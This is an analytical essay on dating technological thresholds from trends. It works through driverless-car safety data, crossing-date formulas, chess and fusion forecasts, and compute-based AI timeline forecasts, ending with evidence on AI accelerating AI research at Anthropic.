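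Crash data could not have helped, because hardly any cars drove without a human before 2020, and test drivers were there to prevent crashes.

Waymo's weekly rides grew from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, and eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* inferred that they would probably reach a million by early 2026. In November 2026, 19 months after the April 2025 count, the figure was a little over half a million. At the earlier growth rate, it would have been about 3.6 million, seven times as many. Weekly rides are a smooth, well-measured quantity with no threshold, so steady past growth and a precise count are not enough for a good forecast. The growth depended on how many cars Waymo bought and where regulators allowed them, and neither had to keep expanding at the same pace.

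### Waymo in late 2026

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026, close to the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock's test requires without a death. Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers on similar streets in the same cities:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
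| Any airbag deployed | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The cars had about 180 crashes with injuries, compared with more than 1,000 that human drivers would have had, and about three serious ones, compared with 58. Each nine is a tenfold reduction in the crash rate, so the 82% reduction in injury crashes is about three quarters of a nine beyond the human rate, and the 95% reduction in serious ones is about 1.3 nines.

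This is Waymo's own analysis, but others broadly agree with it. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It found 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua (*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, 2026) that Waymo's constant changes weaken the evidence from its older miles. The cars also drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026).

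Waymo's advantage over human drivers has stayed about the same since the late 2023 study, which found 85% fewer injury crashes, even as its miles have multiplied. Waymo's injury crash rate rose from 0.41 to 0.67 per million miles, but the human benchmark also rose, from 2.80 to 3.77. Waymo has been adding harder places, and a later method compares it with drivers in the busier districts where it works most. Its cars were already well past the human level by 2023, and the record since then does not show steady gains in relative safety.

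Waymo had 6.0 collisions of any kind per million miles in California from July to September 2026, the lowest rate in the seven quarters on record, according to state data reported by Hubbard (2026) in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. Its remote staff helped stopped cars 161,824 times, or once every 206 miles. That figure is not directly comparable with the 11,017 miles between disengagements in 2018, because a disengagement usually meant that something had gone wrong, whereas a car that stops for help choosing a lane is working as it should.

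On 5 November 2026 three Waymo cars drove into a construction zone on a freeway near San Francisco, and the next day another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped carrying passengers on freeways everywhere. This affected five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026) in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, counts 15 areas in all.

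This was Waymo's second pause of the year. The company had halted freeway rides in May after similar incidents and gradually resumed them from late July. In between, it recalled thousands of cars over the same problem (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). In November it issued two more recalls, each apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One was because cars had entered closed freeway lanes eleven times since the start of October, and the other was because cars failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand. One of the two still had no fix at the end of the month (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

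None of those freeway incidents injured anyone, so they don't appear in the injury statistics, and the human benchmark leaves out freeways anyway. The regulator instead judged whether the cars stay out of places where people are working. Waymo failed that test even though it had met the crash standard for years. Legal permission can also be withdrawn. A forecaster who predicted in 2024 that Waymo would carry passengers on California freeways by the end of 2025 was right, since the service began that November, but the same prediction for the end of 2026 will be wrong unless the state relents this month.

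Waymo still gives more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

### Tesla

Tesla started carrying passengers in June 2025, with 10 to 12 cars and a human monitor in each. By early November 2026 it served seven cities in Texas and Florida with no Tesla employee in the car, according to *特斯拉Robotaxi沃斯堡上线，无安全员服务开启* (2026) from the Chinese technology site IT之家. The fleet has more than 1,300 vehicles, some without a steering wheel or pedals.

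Tesla's robotaxis drove 558,000 driverless miles in their best week through mid-October, while Waymo averaged 3.9 million a week in the spring (Lambert 2026, *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*). On 2 December Tesla announced a total of 10 million autonomous miles, but Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, could not tell whether that includes miles with a monitor on board. Tesla had reported a little over a million unsupervised miles by 3 September (James 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). Adding nine million in the next 13 weeks would have required about 690,000 a week, well above the best week reported above. That is possible if the service grew quickly after mid-October, but the total seems likelier to include supervised miles.

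Tesla now has a robotaxi service, but it started about ten years after the first date Musk promised. A million robotaxis would be nearly 800 times the present fleet.

### Why the cars came late

Unsolved reliability problems are the explanation that best fits the early missed dates. In 2016, Lyft's president promised that most rides would soon be driverless. Two years later, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and investigators found that the software did not expect people to cross outside a crosswalk. Cruise's accident in 2023 and Waymo's trouble with closed lanes are also failures in situations that engineers had not prepared the cars for.

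Regulation was not the main obstacle, since even the lenient states did not have robotaxis by the promised dates. Arizona courted self-driving companies, and 15 states passed laws on autonomous vehicles in 2018 alone, yet no company offered the public a driverless ride anywhere until 2020. Rules probably account for part of the gap between the start of driverless service in Phoenix in 2020 and in San Francisco in 2023, and for Templeton's three companies waiting in London. Most of Tesla's robotaxis are in Texas and Florida, which have fewer restrictions than other states.

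The cost per car matters mainly for wide sale. In 2018 Waymo made deals for up to 82,000 vehicles from Jaguar and Chrysler, and eight years later it has about 4,500. Karpathy suggested to Patel that Waymo has so few cars because they don't yet make economic sense. Hubbard's figures support this, since 48% of Waymo's miles in California carried no passenger last summer. But no company publishes what a driverless car costs it each year, so nobody can check how much of the delay cost explains. Forecasters therefore lack data on cost per mile, the one part of the problem they could have forecast from a trend, as with solar panel prices.

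The loss of funding came too late to be the main cause of the missed dates. Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020, Lyft closed its project in 2021, and Ford and Volkswagen abandoned Argo in 2022. By then, the dates that GM, Google's leaders and Musk had given had passed. The industry was not short of money before that, as investors had put in an estimated $160 billion by late 2022. The missed dates probably drove investors away more than the loss of investors caused the missed dates, although the closures left fewer companies to reach the later events.

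Learning might also fail to carry over between cities, as it seems to have failed to do between countries for nuclear plants. Waymo's crash data mostly count against this. By June it had 87% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in Atlanta after only 8.6 million miles, and 71% fewer in Phoenix after 92 million. Austin is a possible exception. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that it was the only city in the insurance institute's data, which end in 2024, where Waymo crashed more often than human drivers. By June 2026 Waymo reported 84% fewer injury crashes there. The two studies count different kinds of crash, and Waymo probably had few miles in Austin at first, so this is only a hint that some learning is local. Freeways are a clearer example of learning that did not carry over, because driving on city streets did not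 teach the cars to recognise a closed lane.

### Promises and forecasts

Forecasters badly missed the dates for self-driving cars, as the argument from solar panels to AI assumes. Their worst misses were about when the cars would be widely sold. Brin's forecast for the first public service was about three years too early, and McKinsey's was right.

It is harder to show that the kind of quantity being forecast caused the errors, regardless of who made the forecast. Most of the missed dates were promises by people selling something. In 2019 Musk told customers that buying any car other than a Tesla that could become fully self-driving was "financially insane". The pay package that Tesla's shareholders approved for him in 2025 includes a target of a million robotaxis. An executive who gave an honest date of 2030 would have had trouble raising money against a rival who said 2020. Solar trend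 forecasts came from academics who gained nothing from an early date. The two groups of forecasts therefore differ in forecaster and method as well as in the quantity forecast.

Incentives don't fully explain the errors, because Quiggin had nothing to sell and was wrong in the same direction. He attributes part of his error to wishful thinking, since he disliked driving and was getting older. Business Insider journalists forecast 10 million self-driving cars by 2020, though they may just have believed the companies. Brooks also had no product to promote, and his 2032 prediction was wrong in the opposite direction, at least on the ordinary reading. When independent people disagree by a decade or more about the same event, it is probably hard to date.

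The disengagement calculation is the closest to a fair test because it applies a solar forecaster's method to cars. It gives dates from 2020 to 2031 for the same event, using the same data. A forecaster in 2020 should have reported that whole range, which would have been more useful than any executive's date but far less precise than a solar forecast. Most of the spread comes from not knowing how many disengagements would have been crashes, and the rest comes from having only five years of data. More years of data would have reduced the rest if Waymo had kept testing on the same streets.

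## Turning a trend into a date

Extending Waymo's disengagement record gave dates eleven years apart for the same event. A few formulas show how much each unknown contributed to that spread, and they apply to any trend approaching a threshold.

### Distance divided by speed

Measure the trend on a logarithmic scale, so that steady percentage progress is a straight line. Let d be the distance from the latest value to the threshold and v the distance the trend covers in a year. For a falling cost, v is the μ of Moore's law. The crossing date, when the trend reaches the threshold, is about

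d/v

years away. Random shocks make it earlier or later. In the random walk that Farmer and Lafond use, shocks with volatility K typically add up to K√T after T years. A trend that has fallen behind by that much needs K√T/v extra years to catch up. Since T is d/v, the variance of the crossing date is about

dK²/v³

The forecaster may also have put the threshold in the wrong place. If it lies δ further along the scale, the trend reaches it δ/v years later than forecast.

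A 2008 survey asked experts about a solar module price of $0.30 per watt. To reach it from the 2013 price of $0.82, the log price has to fall by ln(0.82/0.30), or 1.01. At 0.10 a year, that takes about ten years, so the trend reaches $0.30 in 2023. With a volatility of 0.15, the typical error in that date is 0.15 × √10 / 0.10, or just under five years, assuming the forecaster knows the true rate of decline and shocks are independent. Estimating the rate from 33 yearly changes raises the error to 5.4 years, and letting shocks carry over from one year to the next raises it to about seven.

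Judging from the 2013 and 2025 prices and the size of the glut in between, panels probably passed $0.30 between 2018 and 2020. The forecast date was therefore three to five years too late, within the forecast's typical error. If the target meant 2025 dollars, δ would be about 0.3 and the forecast date would move back by three years.

Errors in the date are larger on the late side, because a delay gives shocks more time to build up. Even if the forecaster knows the rate of decline, the 95% range for the $0.30 panel runs from about four years to about 22.

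Farmer and Lafond give odds for each year instead of a single date. To find the chance that solar modules will cost less than a rival technology in a given year, they take G, the gap in log cost that the two trends imply for that year, and divide it by S, the typical error in the gap:

P = Φ(G/S)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives 50% for a gap of zero and 84% for a gap of one typical error. S grows with the forecast horizon and combines the two volatilities as √(K₁² + K₂²).

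Their example is an imaginary rival that costs a third as much as solar in 2013 and on average gets no cheaper. Solar needs ln 3 / 0.10, or 11 years, to catch up, so the crossing date is 2024. Their inputs give these odds that solar is cheaper:

| Year | Rival's cost never varies | Rival as volatile as solar |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 10% | 18% |
| 2024 | 50% | 50% |
| 2030 | 72% | 66% |

The rival's volatility doesn't move the crossing date, but it brings the odds before and after that date closer to even. Six years after the crossing date, there is still about a 30% chance that solar costs more than its rival. The formula also gives the odds for each year separately, and a technology can cross a threshold and then go back, as battery packs for electric cars did at $100.

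### When the threshold is vague

Suppose a machine's failure rate halves every year, and nobody knows whether the public will accept human-level safety or insist on a machine ten times safer. On the logarithmic scale, δ is ln 10, or 2.3, and v is ln 2, or 0.69, so the date is uncertain by 3.3 years. If failures halve every 3.6 months, the date is uncertain by only one year. If the failure rate fell as slowly as the cost of solar modules, the date would be uncertain by 23 years.

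A vague threshold therefore shifts the forecast date by fewer years when the trend is fast. That vagueness explains most of the spread in the Waymo dates. The threshold depends on whether every disengagement would have been a crash or only one in 26, so δ is ln 26, or 3.3. At 37% growth a year, that accounts for about ten of the eleven years between the dates.

A fast trend does not reduce uncertainty about the threshold, though. The error in the date, as a share of the wait, is δ/d at any speed. If the threshold turns out to be two nines away instead of one, the wait is twice as long as expected, whether each nine takes three years or one. A regulator who needs two years to write safety rules is worse off with the fast trend, even though its date is more precise.

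Speed also reduces the error from random shocks less, because faster trends are more volatile. Across the 53 technologies that Farmer and Lafond studied, volatility K was roughly 0.02 + 0.76v, where v is the trend's speed. For fast trends, K/v is therefore close to 0.8, so a crossing expected in four years has a typical error of about 1.6 years, whatever the exact speed. Farmer and Lafond know of no reason to expect this pattern in advance, and it comes from cost data, so it may not hold for failure rates.

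A failure rate can also fall slowly while the resources behind it grow fast. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) works this out for language models, which write an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has a small chance L of being wrong, the chance that an answer of N tokens contains an error is about NL. L falls as a power of training compute, so the number of nines of reliability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute.

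The line is shallow, however. Under one well-known scaling law, halving the error rate takes roughly 90 times the compute, so cutting it tenfold, which adds one nine, takes about three million times as much. If compute grew tenfold every year, each nine would take six and a half years, and a standard that was vague by one nine would make the date uncertain by six and a half years. Like the formula for tasks with many steps, the calculation assumes that errors are independent and that nobody catches them, so real systems may improve faster.

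### Four conditions for a good date

The formulas give a useful date only if four conditions hold:

1. People measure the quantity that decides the event, or something tightly linked to it.
2. The forecaster knows where on that scale the event happens.
3. The trend has a record long enough to estimate its speed and volatility.
4. Whatever has been driving the trend continues.

A forecaster can check the measurements and the record before forecasting. The threshold is sometimes set by definition, as with a price, and sometimes a guess. Nobody can check in advance that the trend's drivers will continue, but a forecaster can ask what they are and who pays for them. The forecast of a $100 battery pack met every condition except that its drivers continue, since a shortage of cells and higher taxes and tariffs interrupted the fall in price. Forecasts for self-driving cars lacked both a known threshold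 and a long record.

### Beating the world chess champion

Chess ratings measure skill by results. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about three out of every four points. The scale is already close to logarithmic, since each extra 200 points multiplies the odds of winning by about the same factor, so a forecaster can extend a trend in ratings directly. *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society* (2012) calls the rise of chess programs from about 1500 in the mid-1960s to about 3200 in 2011 "strikingly linear".

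Exponential growth in computing power produces a straight line in chess ratings. *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, 1990) explains that looking one half-move further ahead means examining about six times as many positions, and that each extra half-move had added about 200 rating points. According to *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022), the computing power that chess programs used grew 38% a year from 1957 to 2019. That is enough for an extra half-move every 5.6 years, or about 36 points a year. The measured gain was 37.6 points a year.

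In the same study, computing power explains 88% of the variation in ratings. Two quantities that both rise for sixty years will correlate even if neither affects the other, so the match with the search arithmetic is better evidence that computing power raised the ratings.

In 1988 Hitech, a chess machine built at Carnegie Mellon University, became the first computer to pass a rating of 2400. Berliner (1988), in *HITECH Becomes First Computer Senior Master*, noted that the best computer rating had risen 965 points in 22 years, which he rounded to 45 a year, and that if this continued a computer would be world champion by 1998. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match in 1997. The wait is the gap between the champion's rating and the best computer's, divided by the yearly gain. With the champion at 2800, the gap of 395 points takes about nine years to close, which gives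 1997. Hsu and colleagues put Kasparov's best rating at about 2900 on the scale they used for their own machine, which gives 1999.

Many other people forecast the date. Open Philanthropy (2016) quotes a prediction by Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research. In *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?*, a post to an internet chess group, Whitley (1993) reported a forecast by the chess master David Levy and a survey of experts. One of those experts, Robert Hyatt, replied with a new date. The table compares these forecasts with the actual year, 1997.

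| Made in | By | Basis | Date given | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1950s | Simon | Judgment | Late 1960s | About 30 years too early |
| 1986 | Levy | Ratings from 1967 to 1985 | 1994 | 3 years too early |
| 1988 | Berliner | Ratings since 1966 | 1998 | 1 year too late |
| 1989 | 43 experts and strong players | Opinion | About 2000 (median), 2005 (mean) | 3 and 8 years too late |
| 1990 | Hsu and colleagues | A planned machine | "perhaps as soon as 1992" | 5 years too early |
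| 1993 | Hyatt | Positions that programs misjudged | 2010 to 2020 | 13 to 23 years too late |

The two people who extended the ratings trend came within three years of the actual date. Levy answered 2014 in the 1989 survey, and his graph would have given a much better forecast. Simon had no such graph, because programs could barely play a full game when he made his prediction.

Hsu and colleagues applied a sound relation between speed and strength to a machine that did not exist yet. They expected it to search a thousand times faster than their current one, play its first game in 1992 and reach a rating of 3400. The machine that won in 1997 was rated a little over 2700, according to Moravec's *Robot* (1998). A trend in ratings already includes the usual delays in building machines, which an engineer's plan often leaves out.

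Hyatt, who wrote the program Cray Blitz, had answered 2000 in the survey. Four years later he was less hopeful, because programs could not tell whether a lone advanced pawn would win the game or be lost, and could not search far enough ahead to find out. Sceptics about driverless cars make a similar argument about odd situations on the road. But Deep Blue only had to outscore Kasparov over six games, so it could misjudge some positions and even lose a game, whereas a car that is excellent on average can still be too dangerous to use. Chess therefore shows that some capability thresholds can be dated, but it is little guide to reliability thresholds.

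Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist, often gets credit for the chess forecast. In *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), three years after the match, he said that he had calculated 1998 for his 1990 book *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, and that this was "overly conservative by one year". Kurzweil (1992), in *A Formula for Intelligence*, was less exact. He rated computers at about 2600, gaining 45 points a year, and the champion at 2800, so that overtaking was "only a matter of a few years". His numbers give 4.4 years, or early 1997. The method worked, but Berliner had published the date 1998 two years before Kurzweil's book.

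The forecasts look good partly because people scored them by a match, Deep Blue's 1997 win over Kasparov. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) finds that the top computer rating passed the top human rating only in 2006, when the program Rybka reached 2902 and Kasparov stood at 2851. By that standard, Berliner's date was eight years too early. Deep Blue's special chips probably explain some of the nine-year gap, since Rybka ran on ordinary computers. Members of Whitley's group had already argued over whether "defeat" meant a game or a match, and one of them gave 1996 for a game and 2020 for a match.

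Kurzweil's 1992 column also explains why the same method would have failed for the board game Go. Meaningful sequences of moves in Go are so long that searching ahead does not produce good play, so faster computers alone would not have enabled programs to beat the best players. He suggested that neural networks might supply the missing judgment, and programs that used them began beating the best human players in 2016. In 1992 nobody had a performance trend for such programs to extend.

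### Fusion breakeven

Fusion reactors release energy by joining light atomic nuclei, which requires an extremely hot gas called a plasma. Researchers track progress with the triple product, which is the plasma's density times its temperature times how long it holds its heat. Gain is the energy the fusion reactions release divided by the energy the heating delivers to the fuel, and a long-standing goal is breakeven, a gain of one.

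The triple product rose quickly from the 1960s to the 1990s, mostly in tokamaks, doughnut-shaped machines that hold the plasma with magnets. A forecaster in 1997 had a measured quantity, about thirty years of data and a threshold that looked close. But then the tokamak record stalled. Wurzel and Hsu (2025), in *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, date the best tokamak triple product to 1996, at the American machine TFTR, and the best tokamak gain to 1997, at JET in Britain. No tokamak had beaten either by August 2025. (ITER's *Fusion Energy* instead credits the record triple product to Japan's JT-60.)

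The trend depended on new machines, and the next large one is late. Fusion Energy Base's *Measuring Progress in Fusion Energy* gives the mid to late 2030s as the date for the expected result from ITER, which 35 countries are building in France, so ITER will probably not match the old pace of progress until then. ITER's members have also redirected their own tokamak programmes since the 2000s. JET's last two campaigns with full-power fuel, in 2021 and 2023, aimed to produce long pulses and prepare for ITER. They set records for the total energy released, but with gains of only 0.33 and 0.37. In the formula, v had fallen to about zero, so d/v gave no useful date even though d was small.

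The threshold was also harder to place than it looked, because plasmas with the same triple product can have different gains. Extra temperature cannot make up for a shortage of density or confinement time. TFTR set its record at an unusually high temperature, yet JET had the higher gain. MagLIF, an American experiment that compresses its fuel magnetically, has reached a triple product that would mean breakeven in a tokamak at about 20 kiloelectronvolts (keV), a unit of plasma temperature. But MagLIF's plasma was at 2.6 keV, so it was far from breakeven.

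Breakeven came from a different kind of machine. On 5 December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California, which fires lasers at a tiny capsule of fuel, reached a gain of 1.5, and by April 2025 it had reached 4.13. Under a looser definition, it had already achieved ignition in August 2021. These gains count only the laser energy that reaches the target as input. A power plant has to count the electricity that the lasers draw, and Wurzel and Hsu suggest tracking gain on that basis next. Extending the trend in tokamak results could not have predicted when lasers would reach breakeven, and the laser result can't be used to predict when a fusion power plant will work.

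### Who pays for the trend

Chess and fusion both had decades of measured progress towards a yes-or-no event, but they differed in who paid for the progress to continue. Chess programs improved whenever computers got faster, and buyers with no interest in chess paid for that. Fusion needed governments to fund and build one particular machine, ITER. A forecaster in the 1990s could have noticed this and trusted the fusion trend less, even without knowing how long ITER would take.

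Thresholds can therefore sometimes be dated accurately, and cost forecasts can miss. Berliner dated a threshold to within a year from a decade away, while the date for a $100 battery pack has already slipped, even though its unit cost has a good forecasting record. Chess is only one success, and people remember the forecast because it came true. But its forecasters had published their data and method beforehand, and the same method explains why the fusion and Waymo dates were wrong.

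## Forecasting AI from computing power

Chess programs got stronger on computers that people were buying for other reasons. Today a handful of companies buy most of the chips used to train AI models, and they buy them for that purpose. A forecast that extends the growth of computing power therefore depends partly on how much those companies keep spending.

Forecasters start from training compute because they can estimate it from the number of chips a company used and how long the chips ran. To forecast a date from it, they have to trace the steps by which money becomes useful work. *Trends in AI* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, gives growth rates for most of these steps.

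| Link | What people measure | Recent pace | Behaves like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | Cost of the largest training runs | 3.5 times a year | A budget that companies choose |
| Price of computation | Chip performance per dollar | 1.49 times a year since 2023 | A cost curve |
| Training compute | Operations per training run | 5 times a year since 2020 | A smooth trend, the product of the two above |
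| Better algorithms | Compute needed for the same result | Falls to about a third each year | A cost curve, measured indirectly |
| Benchmark scores | An index of many tests | 14 points a year since September 2024 | A smooth trend on average, a threshold for some single skills |
| Useful work | No agreed measure | Unknown | A threshold |

The first two rates multiply to about 5.2, close to the third. On a logarithmic scale, rising spending accounts for about three quarters of the growth in training compute, and cheaper chips account for the rest. If spending stopped growing, a tenfold increase in compute would take nearly six years instead of about 17 months.

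The price of computation most resembles the solar record, though Epoch AI's figure covers only a few years and the gains were uneven. Performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to a new generation of Nvidia chips.

Researchers estimate the gain from better algorithms indirectly, by comparing the cost of reaching the same benchmark score in different years and removing the part of the decline that comes from cheaper chips and competition. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given score has fallen by a factor of five to ten each year and attributes a factor of about three to algorithms, though others assume five. Training compute is growing fivefold a year, so effective compute, the forecasters' term for the two combined, grows between 15 and 25 times a year.

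### What scaling laws predict

A language model learns by predicting the next word, or part of a word, in a huge amount of text. Scaling laws describe well how its average prediction error falls as compute grows. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted the average error of its GPT-4 model from models trained with no more than a ten-thousandth of the compute.

A language model's average error covers every kind of text at once. If one word in 10,000 is the answer to a sum, a model could go from hopeless to perfect at arithmetic while its average error hardly changed. A forecaster who knew next year's average error therefore wouldn't know which skills the models would have.

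*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei and colleagues, 2022) collected tasks, such as adding three-digit numbers, on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that most of these jumps came from how the tasks were scored. If a model must get all five digits of an answer right to earn credit, raising its accuracy per digit from 50% to 90% increases its score from 3% to 59%. The same model's score improves smoothly if it earns credit for each correct digit.

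Later work partly supported both sides. Du and colleagues (2024) found that some abilities still appear abruptly under smooth scoring, once average error falls below a level that differs from task to task. Snell and colleagues (2024) gave small models extra practice on a task and could sometimes predict from the results whether a model trained with up to four times the compute would have the skill. At the present growth rate of compute, that gives about ten months' warning.

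Progress has looked much smoother when averaged over many tests. Greenblatt (2025) noted in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's had brought no very large jumps. But the rate of progress does change. Epoch AI combines 37 benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and finds that its growth rate rose by 90% in April 2024, roughly when developers began training models to reason at length before answering. Someone extending the index's trend in 2023 would have underestimated the later growth rate by nearly half, for a reason that the earlier scores did not reflect.

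### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, based a forecast of transformative AI on computing power. Transformative AI here means AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She estimated how much computing power it would take to train such a system and when somebody could afford it.

For the first question she used analogies with biology. A human brain may do the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and 32 years is about 10⁹ seconds, so learning to be an adult takes about 10²⁴ operations. Evolution gives a much higher figure. All the nervous systems alive at one time might do 10²⁵ operations a second, and they have existed for about 10¹⁶ seconds, for a total of about 10⁴¹ operations.

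Cotra gave 65% of the weight to three versions of an estimate that falls between the lifetime and evolution figures. She used scaling laws to estimate how much training a neural network would need if it did as much computation as a brain. The answer depends on how long a stretch of thinking each training example has to cover, and she considered lengths from one second to a billion seconds, or about 30 years. She gave 5% to the lifetime figure, 10% to the evolution figure, 10% to an estimate based on the size of the human genome, and the last 10% to the chance that all of these were too low.

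She then estimated when the compute would become affordable. She assumed that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years and that better algorithms would halve the amount required every two to three years. Spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to about 1% of a large country's economy. She took the chance of transformative AI by a given year to be the chance that somebody could buy the required compute by then. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* reports that this gave a 10% chance by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052.

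The crossing date depends most on how much compute is required. Under Cotra's assumptions, effective compute grows by a factor of about 2.5 a year after 2025, or 0.39 powers of ten. The length of a practice example alone is uncertain by nine powers of ten, or 23 years of growth at that rate. Using the evolution figure instead of the lifetime figure delays the crossing date by 43 years, and by longer once spending reaches its limit.

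Random variation in the trend matters much less than uncertainty about how much computing power a capability requires. Suppose the requirement is ten powers of ten away, a wait of about 26 years. If compute is as volatile as the fast-improving technologies that Farmer and Lafond studied, the typical error from shocks is about four years. If the estimated requirement could be off by a factor of 10,000 either way, that adds an error of ten years, so forecasters could measure chip prices perfectly and still not know in which decade the capability would arrive.

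Cold Takes' *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* defends the method on roughly these grounds, while agreeing with most of the specific criticisms. Setting bounds is a reasonable use of such a wide range, but people mostly quoted the median.

### How the 2020 forecast looks now

In August 2022, Cotra moved her 50% date from about 2050 to 2040 and gave a 15% probability by 2030. An important reason was that she had lowered the threshold. She now thought that AI able to automate AI research would be enough, because it could develop the other capabilities, and that such a system might not need practice examples covering long stretches of work.

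The Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2026) says the 2020 report was right about the importance of scale and has held up better than most of its critics, but that a date in the 2050s no longer looks plausible. Most current estimates fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s.

Much of that change comes from the growth rate. Compute has grown fivefold a year and algorithms have improved threefold a year, so effective compute has grown by 1.18 powers of ten a year, three times as fast as Cotra assumed. At that rate, the growth she expected between 2025 and 2052, allowing for the limit on spending, would take about eight years. Her requirement would then give a median of about 2033.

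The table extends the measured rates from the start of 2027. Its baseline is GPT-3, which OpenAI trained in 2020 with about 3 × 10²³ operations. From that baseline, effective compute is now equivalent to about 10³¹ operations with 2020's algorithms.

| Requirement (operations, 2020 algorithms) | Date if every trend continues | Date if spending stops growing after 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ (a human lifetime) | Passed around 2021 | Passed around 2021 |
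| 10³³ | 2028 | 2028 |
| 10³⁵ | 2030 | 2030 |
| 10³⁷ | 2032 | 2033 |
| 10⁴¹ (all of evolution) | 2035 | 2039 |

Faster growth has brought the dates closer together but does not show which row is right. Only the lowest figure has been clearly tested, since models passed a lifetime's worth of operations years ago and did not transform the world at that point.

The middle column becomes unrealistic further down. If spending grew 3.5 times a year until 2035, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $42 trillion, more than the yearly output of the United States. Epoch AI expects present trends to continue through 2030, so the growth rate in the last column changes after that year.

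Chips may run short as well. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, while the compute used in the largest training runs has grown fivefold a year. The share of the supply that those runs need therefore doubles every year, unless companies train for longer. If the largest run used 1% of the supply today, the largest run in less than seven years would need all of it at these rates.

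### A faster slope at Anthropic

Algorithms could improve faster even if spending slows, because AI models now help write them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at the AI developer Anthropic studying whether this was happening. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on internal data and about fifteen interviews with staff.

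Anthropic scores its models on its own version of the Epoch index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that the score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration and that other factors played a larger part in late 2025.

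Outsiders can't check much of this. METR states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep confidential information from other developers. The published estimate of 80% is therefore METR's judgment. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) adds that Anthropic's own staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed.

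Other interpretations of the scores are also possible. When METR included models from every developer, the acceleration was only 1.4 times. Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow, making the recent rate look more impressive, or its models may have become better fitted to the benchmarks. Epoch AI's own index shows no comparable break in public models. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 the following September, a gain of about 14 points a year, which matches the pace since 2024.

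Part of the rise could also be a single jump. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that it fits quite well with a jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, plus a slope 1.63 times the old one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that public models alone could suggest a jump and no lasting change, but argues that the unreleased models on METR's graph rule that out. Both readings include a steeper slope.

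In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI was writing most of its production code, according to Decrypt. A month later the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said using AI to build its successors was a major factor in recent gains, so the company's position is unclear. If the speed-up is real but limited to one or two companies, it will appear late in an industry-wide trend.

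### Why a doubled rate needs more than doubled research

Capability depends on both training compute and algorithms. METR found that compute was not growing faster than before, so all of the extra speed had to come from algorithms. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that algorithms would have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before to double the overall rate of progress. She settles on 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty about how much AI contributed to the speed-up.

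Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. In Cotra's simple formula, progress in algorithms is proportional to the square root of labour times the square root of compute for experiments. If compute doesn't change, researchers must get nine times as much done for algorithms to improve three times as fast, so the range of speed-ups needed becomes 4 to 9 times. Because each improvement is harder to find than the last, she estimates that the speed-up needed today is perhaps ten times, with great uncertainty.

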